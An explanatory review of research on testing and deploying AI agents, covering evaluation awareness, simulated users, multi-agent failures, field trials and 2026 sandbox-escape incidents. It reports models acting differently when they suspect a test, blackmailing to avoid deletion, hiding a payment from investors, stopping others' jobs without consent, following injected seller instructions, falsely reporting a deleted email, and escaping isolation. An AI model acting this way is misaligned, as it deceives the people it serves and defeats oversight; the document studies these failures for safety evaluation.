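Suppose a model thinks it is being tested in 90% of tests and 5% of real cases, and misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it thinks so and 2% of the time when it doesn't. It then misbehaves in about 0.3% of tests and 1.9% of real cases, so the tests greatly understate the risk. If the two misbehaviour rates are swapped, it misbehaves in 1.8% of tests and 0.2% of real cases, so the tests overstate the risk. The direction of the error depends on whether the model behaves better or worse when it thinks it is being tested, and models differ on this.

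People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect models to behave better in tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments that support this. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. The speaker cautions that the cause isn't settled, because suppressing a feature could affect the model's behaviour in other ways.

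Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini three sets of contrived scenarios, including one in which it could avoid deletion by blackmailing an employee, and read its reasoning. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it described a scenario as a trap or a safety test, but more often when it described the scenario as a puzzle or a role-play. In one case, it wrote that the solution to the puzzle was "undeniably" blackmail. The researchers have no direct evidence that this interpretation caused the behaviour, but they conclude that such tests often can't set either an upper or a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use.

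In the tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, more realistic audits revealed more concerning behaviour in the Claude models and in Gemini but less in GPT-5.5, so the results fit neither pattern completely. They attribute this to the method, which made the audits longer and less blatant as well as more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often complied with harmful requests when they were hidden in routine work than when they were obvious. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator, which the more realistic audits no longer provoked. The auditor also departed considerably further from its seed instructions when testing GPT-5.5. A change in the score after such an intervention therefore can't be attributed to awareness alone.

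The findings conflict less if the effect depends on what a model takes the test to be for. A purchasing agent that identifies an emulated shop as a safety test may guard the budget with unusual care, while one that takes the shop for a game with no real money may spend freely. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that react to signs of a test because unfamiliar inputs disturb them from models that pursue different aims when they detect a test. More varied tests can expose the first kind. The second kind is much harder to expose, because a model that misbehaves only when it sees no signs of a test can pass any number of tests that contain them.

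### Simulated users

Simulating a user is harder than emulating a shop, because a shop returns structured data while a user has to behave like a person. Two studies have compared simulated customers with real participants on τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers of an airline and a shop. In both, the participants played the customer according to written instructions, and each study used the same agent for participants and simulated customers.

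*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people recruited for 165 tasks. Its index of similarity to people, from 0 to 100, averages six scores. Four concern the customer's behaviour: style, how much information each message contains, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares the ratings customers give the agent afterwards.

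For each feature of behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the simulator's value s with the human value h:

similarity = 100 × 2·min(s, h) / (s + h)

GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

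The simulators were easier to serve than people. They supplied details that a real customer would leave out at first, and they rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with the general-purpose simulators, so a developer who relied on only the most lenient simulator would have expected a failure rate of 22% instead of 36%.

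More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Four models trained to play users or other human roles did worse than the best general-purpose models. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers had behaved, some features of its behavior moved closer to people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. This was a small first attempt, so a better prompt might still work.

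Even the success rates depend on a program that compares the final database with an expected result. Of the runs that the program marked as failed, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants may have been wrong about some of these runs, since a customer can't see the shop's records.

A simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested 18 of the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, according to how many times in five runs the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, the results at two of the levels were:

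| Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

Part of the first difference may come from how the tasks were chosen. A task on which the agent normally succeeds one time in five has about a 33% chance of failing in all five runs, so some tasks at the hardest level were probably easier than they looked. This choice can't readily explain the second difference, where simulated customers made the agent look too good. Each level had only three tasks, so the exact figures could be quite different with other tasks.

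The average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Changing only the simulator raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of shop tasks. Seshadri and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for several simulators. This shows how much a result depends on the choice of simulator, but the simulators may all share the same excessive politeness.

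Neither study measured whether people read what they approve, which is the behaviour that matters most to the purchasing agent's user. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, warn that a simulated user who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is, and one who is hostile or too literal can make it look less reliable. They would require testers either to justify the simulated user with evidence from real people or to report how much the results depend on the choice. For approvals, a tester could at least run the same purchases with a simulated user who approves everything, to see how much the agent's safety depends on careful reading.

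### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Emulation is very good at finding failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for serious misbehaviour in 14 leading models. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing down a company and had taken $35,000 from its account. The model wrote an investor an explanation of the accounts that left out this payment, and later deleted the line that recorded it when the founder asked. It refused only when the founder wanted it to falsify board minutes.

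Even if the founder's files are slightly inconsistent, a transcript like this gives the developer a specific weakness to look for and fix. To find it in real companies, the developer would have to wait for a fraud. Someone testing the purchasing agent could likewise discover in an afternoon that it hides extra charges from the user, then confirm the problem on a replica or with a small real purchase.

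The same search gives little information about how often failures happen. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model, but the runs were not representative, because the researchers had adjusted the scenarios until some model misbehaved. A model with a low failure rate may be one for which nobody found the version of a scenario that makes it misbehave. Even if the runs had been representative, 20 without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, by the calculation used for replicas. Lynch and colleagues therefore call their rates a rough ballpark.

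Testers also have to choose between looking for failures and making the test realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their realistic audits with an audit that used a similar amount of computing power for more turns and attempts. The most concerning of those attempts revealed more misbehaviour but looked much less like real use.

A developer needs to know the transfer gap to estimate a real-world rate from emulated tests. This gap is the difference between an agent's measured behaviour in a stand-in environment and in the real one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured such a gap at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate in real conversations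 after the release, then compared the two.

Most forecasts for three GPT-5 models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was for how often GPT-5.4 used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had made a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

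This method needs no simulated users, since real people wrote the messages. It also makes models much less likely to recognize that they are being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations. However, the method covers only one reply at a time.

Williams and colleagues also tried emulated tools, using records of OpenAI employees' coding work. A judge mistook the emulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the emulator had the original run, a working copy of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. But an emulator that needs this support loses the method's main advantage, which was that it needed no working software. A developer who has never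 run a purchasing agent would also have no past runs or tool replies to give it.

Suppose the purchasing agent completes 300 emulated purchases without a failure, so its failure rate in the emulated shop is at most about 1%. If real rates could be up to 2.5 times as high as emulated ones, the limit for real purchases would be 2.5%, and with a factor of 21 it would be 21%. With no measured factor, the 300 runs set no limit on the real failure rate, because the agent might fail on something that the emulator never produces. OpenAI's factors come from chat conversations, so they can't be used for shopping. The developer would have to compare emulated purchases with real ones, and repeat the comparison when the model, the emulator or the sellers' behaviour changed.

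## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Purchasing agents share shops, stock and perhaps a bank account, so a guarantee about each agent may not extend to the group. Suppose ten agents draw on one account containing $3,000, and a monitor limits each to spending $600. Even if every agent keeps to its limit, five of them can empty the account when the other five have already agreed to buy laptops. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

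A shared limit would solve the problem in this example. A property that testers have only measured, such as how carefully a model checks its work, is harder to preserve. Recent experiments show that such a property can change a lot when the same model works in a group.

### Teams with a common goal

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team's project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of the eight programmers, who could not message one another.

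One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the result shows which one the agents gave up. In the other task, a program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation.

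The table shows how much worse the teams did than single agents on the safety goals, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest loss on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent alone, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

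Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Controlling for the three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points.

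This is good evidence for the sepsis task, though not proof, because nobody assigned the behaviours at random. For the recommender, the behaviours explained only 16% of the difference, and that share was not statistically significant, so most of the loss must come from something else.

The remedies are on firmer ground, because the researchers did assign them at random. The table shows the average improvement over the unmodified team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison:

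| Set-up | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Together, a safety lead and a written specification made the team safer than a single agent on the sepsis task and recovered about two-thirds of the loss on the recommender. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

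In a third experiment, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Opus 4.1's teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than the single agent, while most other models showed smaller differences. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams' ethics score above the single agent's.

### Agents that serve different users

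In those teams, all the agents worked towards the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose users compete for a shared resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has an agent of their own and the agents can message one another. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Setting | Agents in the team | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
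|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 4, 8 or 16 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share test machines before a deadline | 4 | Value of finished changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic | 17–52 | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
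| Friends share a food order or a booking | 4, 8 or 16 | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | – |

The other models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max, also did worse in teams, but by varying amounts. In the clinic, when a patient's details arrived over several calls, one version of GPT-5.6 succeeded 93% of the time as a coordinator and 57% as a team. When each patient gave all the details in one call, it succeeded 97% of the time as a coordinator and 93% as a team. This suggests that much of that model's loss came from information being split between agents.

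Removing messages between agents lowered Opus 5's score on the computing budget from 30% to 7%. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, removing messages raised the model's success rate from 69.5% to 81%.

In the shared orders, a message could arrive and still have no effect. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not read the message when it paid. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the check, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these orders, compared with 46% when they reran the same orders without it. Letting only a team leader pay made almost no difference.

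A leader did help teams of every size with the computing budget. However, the leader was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. Some of the benefit may come from this difference in instructions. When programmers shared test machines, Opus 5 agents that had the priority order did about as well without a leader as with one.

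A group's score can also hide harm to individual users. In the computing-budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did, according to a language model that judged the transcripts. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because stopping a job frees computing power for a more valuable one. A developer who looked only at total value would have rewarded this behaviour.

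### Markets with agents on both sides

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market that Microsoft built for such experiments. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents deal with 300 businesses' agents, which represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. The benefit to the customer is

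utility = V × F − P

where V is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. If a suitable meal is worth $40, paying $18 for one gives a utility of $22. Paying $18 for a meal without the outdoor table the customer required gives −$18.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. With an ordinary search, total utility fell as the number of results rose from three to 100, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini contacted all of them, but that did not improve its choices.

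One reason may be that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They did so 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third offer. This does no harm when the offers are equal, but an agent that doesn't wait for the others can't know whether they are. A purchasing agent with this habit would pay a fast seller $590 even if a slower one was about to offer the same laptop for $430.

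Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or injected instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and injected instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and there is less evidence on later ones. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much more an agent will pay for a product because of a marketing cue. Its agents responded to only some cues, but they still strongly favoured options that came first.

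In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that sales totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 per sale. On average, agents running on Opus 4.5 sold items for $2.68 more than those running on the weaker Haiku 4.5, and bought them for $2.45 less. Participants didn't clearly notice the disadvantage of having the weaker model. A user can therefore lose more than a tenth of the price even when nobody lies or breaks a rule, and no check on individual messages would detect the loss.

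Both markets were easier for agents than the web is, because the other participants were there to deal with them. By contrast, when de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined four large online merchants in detail, three blocked openly automated visitors from the pages that showed their offers.

### Whether small groups predict large ones

With a cutoff, a verifier can check a small group and draw conclusions about every larger one, provided that all the agents follow a known template. An experiment could suggest a similar cutoff if results stopped changing beyond a certain group size.

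Paliskara and colleagues report results for teams of three sizes, with each team sharing a computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for one version of GPT-5.6. The decline showed no sign of levelling off, but the larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not be the only cause.

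*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. Models wrote strategies for simple games and turned them into programs, which then played in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The programs can't change during a game, so they are much closer to templates than ordinary language-model agents are.

In one game, n players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, for 20 rounds. If the stock is S, a restrained player takes S/2n and a greedy one takes S/n. Let c be the fraction of players who show restraint and k the largest possible stock. The harvest leaves S′ = cS/2, which then grows back to

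3S′ − 2S′²/k

If everyone shows restraint, a full stock stays full. If three-quarters do so in every round, it settles at about 44% of the maximum, and if fewer than two-thirds do, it shrinks towards zero. Only the fraction matters, so 48 restrained players out of 64 have the same effect as three out of four.

The game is therefore no harder for large groups, but some strategies fail in them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in groups of four, even when all the players had instructions to be selfish. In groups of 64, they reached only half the possible score when every player had instructions to serve the common good. Under the same instructions, strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every group size.

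A strategy can easily depend on group size by accident. For example, the rule "show restraint if at most one other player was greedy last round" is easy to satisfy among four players and very hard among 64. A developer who tested Gemini's strategies only in groups of four would have wrongly approved them for larger groups.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instructions earned the most. In the harvesting game, groups of four ended up with 91% of the possible score, compared with 15% for groups of 64, where selfish instructions had taken over. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) instead varies the size of the whole population, in a game where players contribute to avert a shared loss. Copying within a single group favoured the smallest contributor, while copying in a larger mixed population favoured players who contributed exactly their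 fair share, at least when the risk was moderate or high. Larger groups can therefore hurt cooperation, while drawing groups from a larger population can help it.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why the proof of a cutoff for robots on separate tracks doesn't carry over to language-model agents. That proof enlarges a small system by adding robots that copy an existing one, which is harmless because the robots barely affect one another. In the experiment, nine agents chose between resource A, which could serve six of them, and resource B, which could serve two. They had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. In one condition, all nine Claude Haiku agents chose A in all 24 runs, so they finished six jobs out of a possible eight. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of three-quarters, they would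 have finished about 7.4 jobs on average.

None of these results supports a cutoff for language-model agents. They also provide little evidence about open systems, because outsiders could not enter their own agents in any of the experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues used fixed teams, and Paliskara and colleagues set the number of users in each scenario. Microsoft's software lets any program register as an agent, but in the experiments the researchers supplied every agent, and none learned from earlier trades. Project Deal was open only to employees.

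### Problems an interface could remove

Some of the failures come from what the shared software allows, so its operator could prevent them:

| Problem | Change to the interface | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pays before reading a message about the order | Block payment until it has read its messages | Opus 5 honoured 73% of requests on a second attempt, compared with 46% without the block |
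| An agent stops another user's job | Give that power only to the job's owner or a team leader | Prevents it by construction, if there is no other way to stop a job |
| A buyer's agent accepts the first offer | Show all offers together after a deadline | None from these experiments |
| Every agent chooses the same resource | Have the platform assign places | Prevents it by construction, if the platform knows the capacities |

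Showing offers together would stop fast sellers from winning by speed alone, but an agent might then favour whichever offer came first in the list. The platform could shuffle the list separately for each buyer, which would spread the advantage among sellers but would not improve any buyer's choice.

An interface can make an agent read a message but can't make it act on it. Even when the agent that paid could see the special request, the order matched it only 56–68% of the time. In the clinic, when patients' details arrived over several calls, Opus 5's teams failed to book some urgent patients in time. In 57% of these failures, the agent responsible had all the facts it needed. New instructions, including to book such patients the same day and to finish the booking before ending the call, raised the teams' overall success rate from 71% to 95%. This improvement depends on the model following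 the instructions.

The same applies to a safety lead. Software can give one agent permission to change every file, but it can't ensure that the agent tests the program or cares about the patients it misses. A company can at least appoint a lead for its own team, but in a marketplace the agents belong to different owners, and a buyer has no authority to put a lead in charge of the sellers.

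## Observation of deployed agents and incidents

Researchers chose every participant in the group experiments, but a deployed agent deals with whoever turns up, including customers who want free goods and strangers who give it orders. Field studies of deployed agents are few and small, but they have exposed several of the designers' unwritten assumptions.

### A shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, lasted a month, according to Al-Sibai. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could also email a wholesaler, but those emails went only to Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, which played the wholesaler and restocked the shop.

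Willison's *Project Vend* quotes instructions that told an agent running a shop to make a profit, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and discouraged oversized orders. The shop lost money. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. The agent refused to sell harmful items, but employees talked it into giving discount codes, lower prices and free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

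The designers relied on the agent to judge whether a customer's request was reasonable, and on customers not to exploit its willingness to help. A checkout that blocked any sale below cost would have prevented many of the losses even if customers tried to exploit the agent.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and more shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. The agent had better tools and instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It still had no way to pay, so a human saw every purchase. Anthropic made these changes over the same period, and employees were also getting tired of haggling, so the results don't show how much any one change helped.

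A second agent, added to manage the shopkeeper, did little to improve discipline. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. The two agents ran on the same model, so the manager tended to miss the same problems as the shopkeeper.

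One revealing failure began with a vote on the manager's name. An employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion, and the agent accepted this without evidence. After more discussion, it announced that a human employee had been elected chief executive of the business, and the project's supervisors had to step in. The agent could not check who had voted, and nobody had told it who had the authority to change the leadership. A purchasing agent would face the same problem if a seller wrote, "Your user has already agreed to the extra $50."

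### Shops with employees

Andon Labs has since opened shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs other agents and hires people for the physical work, as Fortune (2026) reports. One, a café in Stockholm, opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000 and an agent running on Google's Gemini. By mid-May, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

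An AI agent running a café in Stockholm arranged electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspects that the model had no record of earlier orders because they had dropped out of the text it could read at one time. Some of the early spending was for setup, but the café's finances didn't recover. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

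A similar fault affected an employee at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent there forgot the attendance policy it had written, then later dismissed the employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Both designs relied on the agent to keep track of its past actions and rules. The budget monitor doesn't rely on the agent for this, because ordinary software stores the total. But if the purchasing agent has spent $430 on a laptop and $40 on a charger, and then loses its record of the charger, it could order a second one. The monitor would allow the order because the total would be only $510.

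### Owners and strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that deal with several people. They used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging accounts, a lasting memory, scheduled tasks and tools. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to six agents, and many tried to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

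Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any shell command and edit any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. Some also had administrator rights. The researchers kept the conversations and could compare what an agent reported with the state of its machine and mailbox.

Each agent had an owner, the person who had set it up, but it also carried out most requests from other people that didn't look harmful. One researcher asked an agent owned by someone else for a table of recent emails, saying the matter was urgent. The agent supplied 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails.

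Another agent managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted fake personal data. It refused to give a stranger the social security number in one of the emails. But when the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number, a bank account and medical details. A rule based on who may read the email would have blocked both requests, however the stranger phrased them.

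In a third case, a researcher emailed an agent a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret from its owner, and then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed it and confirmed the order twice, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

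The permissions gave a stranger's message nearly the same power as the owner's, although the arrangement was based on the assumption that the agent worked for its owner. The third case also undermines the assumption that an agent reports its work accurately. An owner who read only the report would have believed that the email no longer existed.

The agents did refuse some requests, such as helping to fake an email's sender, and rejected some attempts to manipulate them. The study provides less evidence about how agents act on their own, because people started most of the actions and the scheduled tasks often failed to run.

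### Who posts on Moltbook

The agent that wiped its email later described the episode on Moltbook, a forum only for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Another agent then put the first agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, although the researcher had given it the password.

Moltbook became famous within days, when its agents appeared to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and declare hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this came from people, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Li also cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, about 88 each, and the news site 404 Media, which found that an exposed database let people post as any agent.

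Li's method uses the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore computes the coefficient of variation of the time between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 5 hours have a mean of 4.5 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.11. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 15 hours have the same mean but a CoV of about 1.35. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as influenced by people, and 29.9% fell in between. None of the six phenomena that attracted the most attention began with a clearly autonomous agent.

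The exact percentages are doubtful. Suppose an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability p each time. In the long run its CoV is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if p is more than 75%. Li's method would therefore place an autonomous agent that often stays silent in the middle group, so 15.3% may be too low. A person's scheduled spam script would instead raise the figure. The upper threshold is more defensible, because √(1 − p) never exceeds 1, though an outage or a change of schedule can also produce a high CoV.

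Li's main check uses an unplanned 44-hour outage of the forum, after which people had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the forum reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the idea that attentive people were running the irregular agents, but not that those people dictated the posts. The size of the difference is unclear because Li elsewhere gives the overall share as 54.8%.

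Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's Moltbook data, with timing so close that one operator probably ran them together, although readers had assumed that each account was a separate AI agent acting by itself. A purchasing agent that counts favourable reviews similarly assumes that the accounts are independent, but twenty reviews from twenty accounts may all come from the seller. Conversely, Reid and colleagues point out that some systems were built on the expectation that they would interact with humans, and that agents are making this expectation less reliable.

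These figures describe only the forum's beginnings. *Form Without Function* (2026), a later study, cites a report that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026.

### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their isolated environment and reached another company's systems.

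The July incident shows that isolation rested on an assumption about software, because a sandbox, like a monitor, depends on complete mediation. If an agent can get out of the sandbox, a test can cause the harm it was meant to measure, yet testers often treat a sandbox as a safe place to find out whether an agent is dangerous.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI doesn't claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach, and it tests them by having teams of its own models try to escape or reach the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and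 reduced standing privileges, so that a fault in one place gives less access to the rest.

Continual testing suits an assumption that any new model could make false. But failed escape attempts are limited evidence, like any clean record, because a more capable model may find a route that earlier ones missed. In September, the isolation failed again when a research model gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI's monitors detected the failure, which is what Seshia asks for when a system can't guarantee an assumption. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

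OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any job running a model on the company's research infrastructure. Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the central system fails. Stopping on failure is a sensible default because an agent gains no extra time by disabling the system. But an agent that makes one tool call per second could make 35 more calls before the halt. Any of them could be a payment, so a central halt can't replace the check before each payment.

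OpenAI also wants written safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A written case would at least have to state claims such as "the environment has no route to the internet", which a reviewer could then challenge.

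The ban on live internet access covers only research and training. After a safety review, OpenAI's employees use the models with access to the internet and company systems. Reviewers therefore have to predict how a model will behave with access it lacked during training.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports rarely include the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong, so readers usually can't calculate a failure rate from them. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. Eighty escapes would be a rate of 0.8% if there were 10,000 runs, but 0.0008% if there were 10 million.

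*Agents of Chaos* has the same limitation by design. It describes eleven cases of failure and five in which the agents mostly held firm, but these counts don't give a failure rate because the researchers chose which cases to pursue and report. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how common they are.

Disclosure is also selective, because the company that ran the agent usually holds the records. Two weeks or more can pass before outsiders learn anything useful, and in the Medicare case it took months. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details about that month's incident, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI's employees can now propose incidents for publication, but if they disagree about one, the company's own Safety Advisory Group handles the dispute.

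Public incident databases depend on what reaches the press. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, classifies events at the San Francisco shop from news articles. Such databases miss small errors, such as an agent ordering someone the wrong charger, because these don't attract reporters the way an experiment with an AI boss does.

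Finally, the agents in these cases worked under unusual conditions, some of which made harm more likely and others less:

| Case | Unusual condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Agents of Chaos* | Unrestricted shell; researchers invited to attack | More failures than in ordinary use |
| OpenAI's evaluation in July | Reduced safeguards, to allow full testing of cyber risks | More failures than in a released product |
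| Project Vend | No way to pay without a human | Less financial damage |
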